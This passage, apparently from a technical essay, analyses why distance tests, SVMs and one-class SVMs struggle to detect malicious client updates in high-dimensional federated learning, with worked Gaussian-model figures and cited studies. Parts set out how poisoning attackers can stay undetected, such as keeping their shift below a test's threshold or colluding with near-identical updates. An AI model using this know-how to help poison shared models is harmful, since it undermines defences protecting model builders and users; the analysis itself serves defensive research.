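Not knowing m makes little difference here. If the server measures each update's distance from the average of the other forty-nine, and those are all honest, the required shift rises from 65 to 66. If five of the fifty are malicious and share the same mu, they pull the average towards them, and the required shift rises to about 72. The required shift is large mainly because the distance adds up the noise in a million coordinates when only one direction matters.

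The fourth-root rule applies to tests that measure distance alone. It does not limit every detector, because a detector can also use information about mu or compare suspected attackers with one another.

### Does another way of measuring distance help?

All these distances are Euclidean, and the Euclidean norm is one of the Lₖ norms. The Lₖ distance between two points is the k-th root of the sum of their absolute coordinate differences, each raised to the power k. Setting k = 2 gives the Euclidean distance, and k = 1 gives the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

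Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim showed in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001) that the absolute gap Dmax − Dmin scales as d^(1/k − 1/2). It therefore grows as √d for Manhattan distance (k = 1), stays bounded for Euclidean distance (k = 2), and shrinks to zero for k = 3 or more. They recommended Manhattan distance for high-dimensional data and also tested fractional values of k below 1. In a clustering experiment with six groups of 10,000 points in 20 dimensions, k = 0.3 put about 99% of the points in the right group, compared with 89% for Euclidean distance.

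The relative contrast is less encouraging. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that for uniform data it falls as 1/√d, and that k affects only a constant factor, √(1/(2k + 1)). Manhattan distance thus has about 29% more contrast than Euclidean distance, and k = 0.1 has about twice as much as Euclidean. Doubling the contrast has the same effect as reducing the number of coordinates from 1,000,000 to 250,000, which would still leave 5,000 coordinates for every update in the round.

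Later work has mostly gone against fractional norms. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help*, compared values of k using an eleven-nearest-neighbour classifier on 37 classification problems from 25 databases. Smaller k gave more contrast but not better classification, and the differences in performance between k = 2, 1 and 0.5 were not statistically significant. Their datasets had at most 5,000 attributes and always more examples than attributes, so they were much easier than a round of federated learning. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, then proved that for a broad class of distributions, including the uniform and the standard normal, the length of a random vector concentrates exponentially fast in d, and no choice of k can reduce the rate to zero. Changing k therefore cannot prevent concentration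 in the Gaussian model, but there are exceptions among other distributions, in which coordinates are too likely to fall near zero, and some of these lie arbitrarily close to well-behaved distributions.

The older argument still appears in research on federated defences. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) says that Euclidean distance "becomes meaningless in high dimensions" and adds Manhattan distance to its detector because the absolute gap in Manhattan distance grows with d. But the average Manhattan distance grows too. In the Gaussian model, the gap between the closest and furthest benign pairs is about 6 in Euclidean distance, where the average is 1,414, and about 5,500 in Manhattan distance, where the average is about 1,128,000. In both cases, the gap is about half a percent of the average.

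A detector needs an attack to change the distance by a lot compared with the ordinary spread, so a wide gap among benign updates doesn't help it. By that standard, Manhattan distance does worse than Euclidean distance in this model. A shift of length 30 spread evenly, at 0.03 per coordinate, raises the average Manhattan distance from a benign update by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for Euclidean distance. If the whole shift is in one coordinate, the Manhattan figure falls to 0.03 and the Euclidean figure stays at 0.32. Noise with heavier tails than the Gaussian can make Manhattan distance the better of the two, and Huang and colleagues combine it with Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Their good test results may therefore well be real, but the growth of the absolute gap doesn't explain them.

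### A measurement from federated learning

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, a proposed defence in which an outside organisation checks the updates, measured concentration directly. They computed

R(d) = log[(Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin]

where Dmax and Dmin are the largest and smallest distances between any two vectors in a set, and plotted it against the dimension. R(d) fell steadily as d rose. They conclude that defences based on Euclidean distance or cosine similarity suffer from the curse of dimensionality, the general name for the difficulties that come with many coordinates.

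Their account of the experiment includes the formula and a graph, but not the number of vectors, the distribution they came from or whether they were real model updates. Random vectors would produce the same trend. In the Gaussian model, a hundredfold increase in d makes the relative contrast ten times smaller, which lowers R by 2.3 if the logarithm is natural. R(d) doesn't distinguish between benign and malicious vectors, so the measurement confirms that distances concentrate but doesn't show how much harder detection becomes.

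Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to detection. It tested FL-OA, which compares each client's update with a trusted one, using only the coordinates that are large or differ most from the other clients' values. They ran it with the top 30% of coordinates and with all of them. The networks had more than ten million parameters, half of the clients were malicious, and each round included 20 clients. Using fewer coordinates gave a more accurate final model in eleven of twelve comparisons. The gains ranged from less than 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points, and the one loss was 0.9 points. This is consistent with surplus coordinates adding noise, but the selection also favours coordinates that an attacker has probably changed, so the gains may not come from having fewer dimensions.

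Distances can also stop separating benign from malicious updates for reasons unrelated to dimension. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, against clients that relabelled cats as dogs. With 20% of the clients malicious, the defence worked for about 20 rounds and then collapsed, and over the next 30 rounds the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. The number of parameters did not change. Che and colleagues attribute the collapse to convergence, which shrinks all updates towards zero. Shrinkage alone can't explain it, because dividing every update by ten leaves their relative distances unchanged. The malicious shift must also have become smaller relative to the differences between honest clients.

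### When extra dimensions help

There is a serious objection to blaming dimension for all this. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) argue that people use "curse of dimensionality" for several separate problems, including distance concentration and irrelevant attributes that conceal the relevant ones. Their tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), states that concentration "per se is not the main problem". Extra dimensions hurt when they carry only noise and help when they carry signal.

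In one of their simulations, they drew 100,000 points from a Gaussian distribution and placed a single outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. With one coordinate, about one ordinary point in 22 is at least as far out. With 100 coordinates, the outlier's squared distance from the centre is 400, while the squared distances of ordinary points average 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so the outlier is 21 of these standard deviations above the average. Distances between ordinary points have also concentrated by then, which makes the outlier easier to detect because few ordinary distances are far from the average.

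Another simulation kept the total at 100 coordinates and varied how many were relevant, giving the outlier ordinary random values in the rest. If ten are relevant, the outlier's expected squared distance is 130, only about two standard deviations above average. Adding irrelevant coordinates until there are a million in total would reduce that gap to 0.02 standard deviations.

Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) had drawn the same distinction in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*. They point out that two Gaussian groups with widely separated means may become easier to tell apart as the dimension grows, provided every coordinate carries information. In the clustered data they generated, with 10 to 640 coordinates, relative contrast fell even when every coordinate was relevant, so low contrast does not prove that groups overlap. They also found that ranking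 points by distance usually remained meaningful when the distances themselves had become hard to interpret.

Even with a good ranking, the server must still choose a cut-off. Zimek and colleagues warn that in high dimensions, a small change in a distance threshold can switch a search from returning nothing to returning everything. In the Gaussian model, a ball around one benign update will usually contain none of the others at radius 1,410 and all of them at radius 1,418.

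The objection is right, and the table above shows both sides of it. An attack of fixed total length gets harder to detect as d grows, because the required shift rises from 6.5 to 206. But an attack that changes every coordinate by a fixed amount gets easier to detect, because the required change per coordinate falls from 0.65 to 0.021. Suppose more generally that an attack changes r of the d coordinates by c each. Its mean squared distance from m then exceeds the benign average by

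rc² ÷ √(2d)

standard deviations. With c fixed, a larger model makes the attack easier to detect only if r grows faster than √d. In an update with a million coordinates, a change of 1 reaches three standard deviations once it affects 4,243 coordinates, or 0.4% of them. A change of 0.1 has to affect about 424,000, or 42%. The attacker chooses both r and c, and can keep rc² below whatever the distance test would notice.

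## Why is a separating hyperplane easy to find but unreliable?

When each update has far more coordinates than there are training updates, an SVM can find a hyperplane that separates the benign training updates from the malicious ones perfectly and with a wide margin, even if the labels are random. This is true even though an attack barely changes the distances between updates, and it contradicts the common claim that no separating margin exists in high dimensions. However, the hyperplane is unreliable for classifying new updates.

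### Every labelling of fifty updates

Give each of n updates a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, in any way at all. A hyperplane separates the two groups if

v·uᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d coordinates of v and the number b. If n is at most d + 1, they have a solution for every choice of labels, provided the updates are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Continuous random noise ensures this. Fifty updates with a million coordinates each give fifty equations in 1,000,001 unknowns, so all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) labellings are separable.

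Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the exact count for any number of points in general position. Hyperplanes can produce

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ labellings, where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For four points on a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that pair opposite corners.

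A hyperplane can separate fifty points under every possible labelling once there are 49 coordinates, under half of the labellings with 24 coordinates, and under only about one in 52,000 with ten. Separating fifty updates perfectly in ten coordinates would therefore be strong evidence that the labels reflect a real difference, while doing so in a million coordinates is no evidence of one.

### A worked example with labels

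Suppose the server has 25 benign and 25 malicious updates from the Gaussian model, all correctly labelled, and trains a hard-margin SVM on them.

To find the margin, consider weighted averages of each group, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The widest gap between the groups equals the shortest distance from such an average of one group to such an average of the other, and the margin is half of that. With weights aᵢ for the benign updates and bⱼ for the malicious ones, the two averages differ by mu plus a weighted sum of noise vectors. Every noise vector has a squared length of about d and is almost at right angles to the others and to mu. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is therefore about

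‖mu‖² + d(Σ aᵢ² + Σ bⱼ²)

Each sum of squares is smallest when all 25 weights are equal, and its value is then 1/25. The shortest distance thus runs between the plain averages of the two groups, and

margin ≈ ½√(‖mu‖² + 2d/25)

If the "malicious" updates are no different from the benign ones, the margin is ½√80,000, or 141.4. With a shift of length 10, it is 141.5. The margin varies by about the same amount, 0.1, from one training set to the next, so we can't tell from its width whether the labels reflect a real difference.

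The accuracy on new updates follows from the same picture. The SVM's vector v is parallel to the line joining the two averages, so apart from a scale factor it equals mu plus the difference between the two average noises. That difference has a squared length of about 80,000, compared with 100 for a shift of length 10. The hyperplane crosses the line halfway. Measured along v, the average new malicious update is ‖mu‖²/‖v‖ away from the average new benign one, so each average is half that distance from the hyperplane. The fresh noise in a new update adds a random amount with standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then

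accuracy ≈ Φ(‖mu‖² ÷ 2√(‖mu‖² + 2d/25))

A server that knew the direction of mu could measure updates along it instead. The groups would then be ‖mu‖ apart, and a threshold halfway between them would have accuracy Φ(‖mu‖/2).

| Length of the shift | Margin | SVM's accuracy on new updates | Accuracy with the direction of mu known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 141.4 | 51% | 93% |
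| 10 | 141.5 | 57% | above 99.9999% |
| 20 | 141.8 | 76% | practically 100% |
| 30 | 142.2 | 94% | practically 100% |
| 40 | 142.8 | 99.7% | practically 100% |

At a shift of 10, the SVM's direction is 88 degrees from the true one, so it is nearly useless. At a shift of 30, it is still 84 degrees off but gives 94% accuracy. The labels help considerably, since a test that uses only the distance from m would get about 62% right at the same shift, even if the server knew m exactly.

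Both formulas assume that the noise is independent, with the same variance in every coordinate and in both groups. They also assume groups of equal size, many more coordinates than updates, and new updates drawn from the same distributions as the training updates. The accuracy is an average over benign and malicious updates. In any one training set, the hyperplane is slightly off-centre by chance, which raises accuracy on one kind of update and lowers it on the other.

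The formulas depend on the length of mu but not on how the attack spreads mu over the coordinates. Even if the whole shift of 10 is in one coordinate, where it is obvious, the SVM is right only 57% of the time. This is because the SVM works with inner products, which don't change when all the updates are rotated together.

### Data piling

With a shift of 10, every training update is on the correct side of the hyperplane, about 141 from it. New malicious updates are also on the correct side on average, but by only 0.18, with a standard deviation of 1.

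The distance of 141 comes almost entirely from noise. Each group average includes 1/25 of each member's own noise vector, so v points slightly towards the noise of every malicious training update and away from that of every benign one. This overlap contributes (d/25)/‖v‖ = 40,000/283, or about 141, to the distance for each training update. The noise in a new update was not used to compute v, so it contributes nothing on average.

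Statisticians call this pattern data piling, because the training points pile up at two positions along v. Hall, Marron and Neeman described the underlying geometry in 2005. Their result, as restated in *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026), is that the rescaled points approach the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, when no direction has a dominant share of the variance. The simplex's edge lengths depend only on the total variance of each group and the distance between the group means. Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima derived the SVM solution for this geometry in *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings* (2017). It weights all points in a group equally, which leads to the margin formula above. They also proved that the error can vanish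 as d grows, but for the Gaussian model their proof applies only when ‖mu‖⁴ is much larger than d. With d at a million, neither a shift of 10 (‖mu‖⁴ = 10,000) nor one of 30 (810,000) meets this condition.

Nakayama and colleagues found a further problem when the groups differ in size or variance. The average of a small group retains more noise than that of a large one, so it is farther from every new update, including new updates of its own kind. Suppose n₁ training updates are malicious and n₀ are benign. The average new malicious update then falls on the benign side of the hyperplane if

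d/n₁ − d/n₀ > ‖mu‖²

With five malicious and 45 benign updates, the left side is about 178,000. The SVM separates its fifty training updates perfectly, but it would label practically every new malicious update benign at a shift of 30 and would still mislabel most of them until the shift exceeded 422.

A difference in variance has a similar effect. With 25 updates of each kind, a shift of 30, and 10% more variance in the benign updates, the SVM labels nearly all new benign updates as malicious.

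The bias can also make the leave-one-out check described earlier badly misleading. With 25 updates of each kind, leaving one out reduces its group to 24 while the other stays at 25. At a shift of 30, this imbalance makes the SVM misclassify about nine in ten of the left-out updates, although its real accuracy is 94%. Leaving out one update of each kind at a time avoids the problem.

Nakayama and colleagues corrected the bias by estimating it from the training data and moving the hyperplane to offset it. They tested this on simulated data in up to 2,048 dimensions, with groups of 10 and 10, 6 and 14, and 10 and 10 with unequal variances. The ordinary SVM did well in the first case, but its error rates for the two groups were very different in the other two. The corrected version did well in all three. In the example with five malicious and 45 benign updates and a shift of 30, the correction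 would raise average accuracy from 50% to about 82%. It moves the hyperplane without turning it, so the direction is still poorly estimated.

### Noise accumulation

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, found the same difficulty in simpler classifiers. One of these assigns a new point to the group with the nearer mean, which requires estimating each group's mean in every coordinate. With 25 updates per group, each estimate is quite accurate, with an error variance of 1/25. But the rule adds up the errors from all the coordinates, and a million small errors can outweigh the signal. Fan and Fan call this noise accumulation.

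For two groups of 25, their formula for the error of this rule gives exactly the accuracy derived above. The two classifiers agree because an SVM that weights all its training points equally draws the same hyperplane as the nearest-average rule. Fan and Fan also proved that, in the worst case, the error approaches 50% if ‖mu‖²√(n/d) shrinks to zero. (They divide each coordinate of the shift by its standard deviation, which is 1 here.)

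Their simulation shows how much useless coordinates can increase the error. It used 30 training points per group and 4,500 coordinates, of which about 90 carried some signal, mostly weak. The rule misclassified 25.2% of test points when it used every coordinate. When it used only the coordinates with the largest differences between the groups, relative to their standard errors, the error fell to as low as 1.3%, depending on how many it used. Projecting the points onto a random direction gave an error of 49.9%.

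When the shift is weak, the accuracy formula simplifies to about

Φ(‖mu‖² ÷ 4√(d/n))

where n is the total number of training updates, half of them malicious. The shift needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as the fourth root of d/n. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) cites a matching result by Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh, who showed that the error of a distance-based classifier goes to zero if ‖mu‖⁴/d goes to infinity.

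This is the same fourth-root growth in d as for the distance test, but a server with labels can offset it by collecting more labeled updates. With 2,500 updates of each kind instead of 25, the SVM would reach 94% accuracy at a shift of just under 10 instead of 30. Simulated attacks could in principle supply that many, but they would help only as far as the simulated updates resemble real ones.

### When every update is a support vector

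In the worked example all fifty updates are support vectors. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that this is typical when the dimension is high enough relative to the number of training points. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, located the transition for isotropic Gaussian data, in which the coordinates are independent and have equal variance. As n grows, the probability that every point is a support vector jumps from near 0 to near 1 around

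d = 2n log n

with the natural logarithm. They call the effect support vector proliferation.

A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. An update fails to be a support vector only if the hyperplane fitted to the other updates already puts it on the correct side, at or beyond the margin. In their setting the hyperplane passes through the origin and the labels are fixed without regard to the data. If d is large, the score that the other updates give to uᵢ is roughly

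Σ yⱼ(uⱼ·uᵢ)/d

summed over all j other than i. Each term has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the total has a standard deviation of about √(n/d). For uᵢ to be a support vector, yᵢ times this score must be below 1. The largest of n independent normal variables is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so all n updates pass if √(2 log n) × √(n/d) is below 1. Rearranging gives d > 2n log n.

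For fifty updates the threshold is about 391 coordinates, far fewer than even small digit-recognition networks have. A server with a million-coordinate model would need more than 46,000 labelled updates to raise the threshold above the model's size. Ardeshir and colleagues ran 400 trials at each combination of n and d for six distributions, some of them discrete or far from Gaussian, and saw the transition in the same place for all six.

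When the variances are unequal, Hsu and colleagues replace the number of coordinates with two measures of effective dimension. The first is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance, and the second is (Σ λⱼ)²/Σ λⱼ² for variances λⱼ. Proliferation is likely when the first is well above n log n and the second is well above n. A model with a million parameters may not meet these conditions if its updates vary mainly in a few directions.

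Both dimension-free error bounds are useless here. In the worked example, the support-vector bound is 50/50 = 1. In the margin bound, even with the origin placed at m, r² is about 1,000,000 and γ² is about 20,000, so r²/(γ²n) is also about 1. Increasing d does not help, because r² and γ² grow in proportion.

However, a classifier can be accurate even when its error bound is 1. At a shift of 30, all fifty updates are support vectors and both bounds are useless, but the SVM is still right 94% of the time.

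A wider margin also doesn't mean a better classifier. In the Gaussian model, if the shift stays at 30 and d rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the margin grows from 21 to 1,414 but accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 56%. In simulations by Muthukumar and colleagues with a fixed number of training points, adding coordinates to isotropic data also widened the margin and raised the test error. When they instead made every coordinate a noisy copy of one number whose sign determined the label, adding coordinates still widened the margin but lowered the test error.

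### When the SVM still generalises

An SVM is known to do well in this regime in two cases, when the group means are far enough apart or when the variance is concentrated in directions that help determine the label.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a guarantee of the first kind. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, then with high probability over the training data, the SVM's error is at most

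η + exp(−c‖mu‖⁴/d)

for some constant c. (They write the formula with half the shift, which only changes c.) Suppose n is fixed and ‖mu‖ grows as a power of d between ¼ and ½. The second term then vanishes, and the error approaches the share of wrong labels, which no classifier can avoid if the labels are flipped at random. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times n² log n, so here a very high dimension is a condition for the guarantee. Since Chatterji and Long leave the constants unspecified, it gives no figure for fifty updates.

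Their result holds even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, as long as the fraction is small. This matters because a server's "benign" examples may include a few undetected attacks. The SVM separates the wrongly labelled points too, but this doesn't distort the hyperplane badly, because the SVM can fit each of them mostly through that point's own noise, which has almost no effect on new points. In the worked example, mislabelling one update in each group of 25 lowers accuracy at a shift of 30 only from 94% to about 93%.

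Irrelevant coordinates help only up to a point. Chatterji and Long simulated 100 training points with 100 weakly informative coordinates, flipped 5% of the labels, and added useless coordinates until there were 3,000 in total. The training error was always zero, but the test error first fell and then rose. They also cite Jin's proof that, under certain conditions, learning from a fixed number of training points becomes impossible if the number of informative coordinates grows no faster than √d. The previous section showed that a simple distance test has the same limit when the change per coordinate is fixed.

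Muthukumar and colleagues studied the other route, in which the variance has a suitable structure. In their model a few favoured directions have a higher variance than the rest, and the label depends on a point's position along one of them. They split the SVM's score into survival, the part of the true signal that remains in it, and contamination, the standard deviation of what all the other directions add on a new point. The error is exactly

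½ − (1/π) arctan(survival ÷ contamination)

so a weak signal is no obstacle if the contamination is weaker still. A ratio of 1 gives an error of 25%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 3%.

In terms of variances, their result is that the error tends to zero if the favoured directions have much more than √(d/n) times the variance of the others, and to 50% if they have much less. Muthukumar and colleagues proved this for SVMs in part of the range, and Hsu and colleagues extended the guarantee of vanishing error to the rest. For a million coordinates and fifty updates, √(d/n) is about 141. Isotropic data have a variance ratio of 1, so the SVM's error tends to 50%. In the simplified accuracy formula above, ‖mu‖² also has to be several times √(d/n) for good accuracy.

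High-variance directions unrelated to the label can also increase the error. Nakayama analysed an SVM with one training point per group and a shift whose squared length equals the total variance (a shift of length 1,000 in the worked example). When no direction dominates, the error approaches zero as d grows. When a single direction at right angles to the shift carries half of the variance, the error approaches 18%, and when it carries 80%, the error approaches 25%. These errors persist because the two training points differ by chance along that direction, which tilts the hyperplane, and new points vary widely along it.

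More training points quickly reduced the damage in Nakayama's simulations. With 4,000 coordinates and half of the variance in one direction, the average error was 17% with two points per group, 2% with five and below 0.02% with ten. But the shift in those simulations was very strong, equivalent to a length of 500 in the worked example. The SVM is much more vulnerable when the shift is weak. At a shift of 30 with 25 updates of each kind, one unrelated direction with a thousandth of the total variance lowers its accuracy from 94% to just under 90%.

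## Why does a one-class boundary fail on new updates?

A server with no examples of malicious updates can't train a two-class SVM, but it can draw a boundary around updates it trusts. With a million coordinates and fifty training updates, that boundary fits the training set so tightly that almost every other honest update falls outside it.

### A ball around fifty honest updates

Suppose the server has fifty benign updates from the Gaussian model and fits an SVDD ball to them. If we measure positions from m, each update is just its noise vector zᵢ. Every zᵢ·zᵢ is then about d, every zᵢ·zⱼ is about 0, and the SVDD dual reduces to

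maximise d − d Σ αᵢ² subject to Σ αᵢ = 1

The sum of squares is smallest when every weight is 1/50, so the centre of the ball is the plain average of the fifty updates. Each training update makes up one fiftieth of that average. Subtracting the centre from it leaves 49/50 of its own noise and takes away 1/50 of each of the other 49 noise vectors, so its squared distance from the centre is about

d × [(49/50)² + 49 × (1/50)²] = 0.98d = 980,000

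A new benign update is not part of the average. Its squared distance is about

d × [1 + 50 × (1/50)²] = 1.02d = 1,020,000

The ball therefore has a radius of about 990, and a new honest update lies about 1,010 from its centre. The squares of these distances differ by 40,000. The squared distance of a new update has a standard deviation of 1,442, so the difference is about 28 standard deviations, and the ball rejects practically every new honest update. It accepts updates near the average, where honest updates almost never fall.

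Allowing slack doesn't help. Setting nu = 0.1 caps each weight at 0.2, but all the weights are about 0.02, so the cap has no effect and the solution is still the ball with all fifty updates on its surface. More data would help, but the gap is 2d/n, so the server would need roughly 1,400 benign updates from a single round to shrink it to one standard deviation.

The failure doesn't depend on the noise being Gaussian. In *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, Campi and Garatti (2020) proved upper and lower bounds on the probability that a new point falls outside an SVDD ball, based on the number of training points on or outside it. The bounds hold for any kernel and any distribution that puts no probability on the surface of any single sphere, provided the points are independent draws. If all fifty training updates lie on the surface, then with 95% confidence the ball rejects at least 84%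 of new benign updates. If only five of the fifty were on or outside it, the ball would reject at most about 27%.

### The same failure with a Gaussian kernel

The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel fails in the same way. Any two benign updates are about √(2d) apart, so their similarity is nearly the same number for every pair:

κ = exp(−2d ÷ 2s²) = exp(−d/s²)

The similarity of an update to itself is 1. The one-class dual then amounts to minimising κ + (1 − κ) Σ αᵢ², which again makes all the weights equal. A training update's score is the average of one 1 and 49 copies of κ, while a new update's score is the average of fifty copies of κ:

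training score = (1 + 49κ)/50, new score = κ

All the training updates have the same score and lie on the boundary, so rho equals that score. Since κ is below 1, a new benign update always scores less than rho.

The size of the shortfall depends on the kernel width s. In *OneClassSVM*, from the Python library scikit-learn, the user sets a coefficient called gamma instead of a width. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−gamma‖u − u′‖²), so gamma is 1/(2s²). By default, gamma is 1 divided by the product of the number of coordinates and the variance of all the numbers in the data matrix. If the coordinates of m vary little compared with the noise, that variance is about 1, which gives gamma = 1/1,000,000 and s ≈ 707. Then κ = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and rho ≈ 0.153, so a new honest update scores 0.135, below the threshold of 0.153. If the coordinates of m varied as much as the noise, the variance would be 2. κ would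 rise to 0.368 and rho to 0.381, so the update would still fall below the threshold.

| Kernel width s | Similarity of two benign updates (κ) | Threshold rho | Score of a new benign update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.020 | practically 0 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 707 (default) | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| 2,000 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| 10,000 | 0.99005 | 0.99025 | 0.99005 |
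| 100,000 | 0.999900 | 0.999902 | 0.999900 |

With a very narrow kernel, each training update resembles only itself, and the detector accepts little besides exact copies of its training set. With a very wide kernel, similarity falls almost in proportion to squared distance, so the boundary becomes the SVDD ball again. *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2018) describes the usual trade-off, in which a narrow kernel flags too many points and a wide one misses many anomalies. The Gaussian model has no good compromise, because the gap between rho and the new score is at least 27 standard deviations of that score at every width.

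A very wide kernel also causes a numerical problem. At s = 100,000, the scores differ by about two millionths, but scikit-learn's solver stops by default once its optimality conditions hold to within 0.001, so the labels it returns may depend on where it stopped. This was more likely in older versions of the library because, until version 0.22, the default gamma was 1 divided by the number of coordinates, regardless of their variance. For updates whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.01, that default gives κ = 0.9998, equivalent to a width of about 70,000 in the table.

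Choosing the width from data is hard without malicious examples. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) points out that standard cross-validation can't do it, because the abnormal class is missing. Held-out benign updates give only the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a detector that accepts everything. The trace criterion needs no labels. It looks for a width at which a low-rank matrix approximates the kernel matrix well, and its developers report very good results on many kinds of high-dimensional data. Such data presumably vary in only a few directions. But in the Gaussian model with the default width, the kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of about 7.6 and 49 of about 0.86, so no low-rank matrix approximates it well.

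Another option is to generate artificial outliers and see how many the detector accepts. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) describes a version that draws Gaussian points and rescales their lengths, and reports that it was not feasible in very high dimensions. The geometry of balls may explain this. If the server scattered points uniformly in a ball of radius 1,010, the probability of a given point landing within 990 of the centre would have more than 8,000 zeros after the decimal point, so the test would make the detector look perfect.

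### Moving the threshold

The server can easily reduce false alarms by keeping the centre of the ball and adjusting the radius so that most of a held-out set of benign updates fall inside. If it sets the radius to the largest distance among 19 held-out updates, another benign update exceeds it with probability 1/20, because each of the twenty is equally likely to be the farthest out. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any continuous distribution, as long as all twenty updates are independent draws from it.

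The signal is still weak, however. A malicious update's squared distance from the centre exceeds an honest one's by ‖mu‖² on average. For a shift of 30, that is 900, or 0.62 standard deviations. With a threshold that flags 5% of honest updates, the detector catches about 15% of malicious ones. In a round with 45 honest clients and five such attackers, it would remove about two honest clients and, on average, fewer than one attacker. The average excess reaches three standard deviations only at a shift of about 66, or 65 if the server knew m exactly. The Gaussian kernel gives the same figures because its score is nearly proportional to squared distance over the narrow range where updates fall.

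The held-out updates must also match the current round's honest updates very closely. If m moves by a vector of length 100 from one round to the next, a tenth of the length of a client's noise, every honest update will be about seven standard deviations too far out for a detector calibrated on the earlier round. If the server produces its benign examples by training on its own clean dataset, and their coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1, the squared distances of real clients will exceed those of the held-out examples by about 20,000, or 14 standard deviations. A distance threshold is far more sensitive to this 1% difference in noise than to a malicious shift of length 30.

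### Judging a round by its own updates

A server without trusted updates may fit the detector to the same round of updates it has to judge. The server must then choose nu, which largely determines how many updates it removes, without knowing how many clients are malicious. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the share of training points classed as outliers approaches nu as the number of points grows.

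Suppose the server has reduced each update to two numbers and fits an SVDD circle to the fifty points with nu = 0.5, scikit-learn's default for the one-class SVM. No weight can exceed 1/(0.5 × 50) = 0.04, and the weights must sum to 1. Barring coincidences, at most three points lie exactly on the circle. The remaining weight must come from points outside it, so at least 22 points lie outside, and nu limits that number to 25. The server therefore rejects between 22 and 25 clients even if all fifty are honest. With nu = 0.1, the same argument gives between two and five rejections, so if ten clients are malicious, at least five of them remain in the average.

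With all million coordinates, nu has almost the opposite effect. The weights in the Gaussian model are all close to 0.02, so none reaches its limit for any nu up to about 0.9. Every update therefore lies exactly on the boundary, and the detector rejects none. In software, the scores will scatter slightly around the threshold, and which clients fail may depend on rounding.

An attacker benefits from this too. An unusual update gets a larger weight, which pulls the centre of the ball towards it, and the ball rejects it only once its weight reaches the limit. Suppose one of the fifty updates has a shift mu and the ball gives it weight a. The ball touches that update and all the honest ones when

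‖mu‖²(1 − 2a) = 2d(50a − 1)/49

Setting a to its limit gives the smallest shift that leads to rejection, which is about 211 for nu = 0.5 and about 782 for nu = 0.1. Measuring each update's distance from the average of the other forty-nine needs a shift of only 66. In the fitted ball, a shift of 66 raises the attacker's weight from 0.020 to 0.022, an increase of three times the usual spread of the weights, but the detector's accept-or-reject rule doesn't use this information.

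This is an extreme case of a known weakness of the one-class SVM. According to scikit-learn's user guide page on *outlier detection*, the method is sensitive to outliers and so does not perform very well at finding them in the data it was fitted to. It is better suited to novelty detection, where the training set is clean and only new points might be outliers.

Contamination is worse when attackers cooperate. Five attackers who send identical vectors cannot all be outside the ball at nu = 0.1. To be outside, each would need the maximum weight of 0.2, but these weights would add up to 1 and put the centre at the attackers' shared vector, which is inside the ball.

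Collusion can also make malicious updates look more typical than honest ones. As nu approaches 1, all the weights of a one-class SVM become equal, and an update's score becomes its average similarity to all the updates in the round, including itself. With the default kernel width, an honest update scores about (1 + 49 × 0.135)/50 = 0.153. Each of five identical malicious updates, if their shift is small, scores (5 + 45 × 0.135)/50 = 0.222, because it is identical to four others. The malicious updates would outscore the honest ones until their shift reached about 1,009, slightly more than the length of an honest client's noise.

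Exact copies are easy to spot because no two honest updates are close together. But the attackers can add noise to their copies. If their updates are 1,000 apart instead of the usual 1,414, their similarity to one another is 0.368 and they still score 0.171.

Hussein and Anwar review several variants of SVDD that try to limit the damage from contaminated data. One estimates the density around each training point from its nearest neighbours and gives points in dense regions more influence, which draws the ball towards them. This should help against scattered measurement errors, but it could backfire against colluding clients, because when honest updates are widely separated, the attackers form the only dense region. Another variant, by Wang and Cha, reduces the weight of points that look extreme when projected onto some direction. But with a million coordinates and fifty updates, every update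 looks extreme in some direction, for the same reason that a hyperplane can separate any labelling of the updates.

### How many updates would it take to learn the region?

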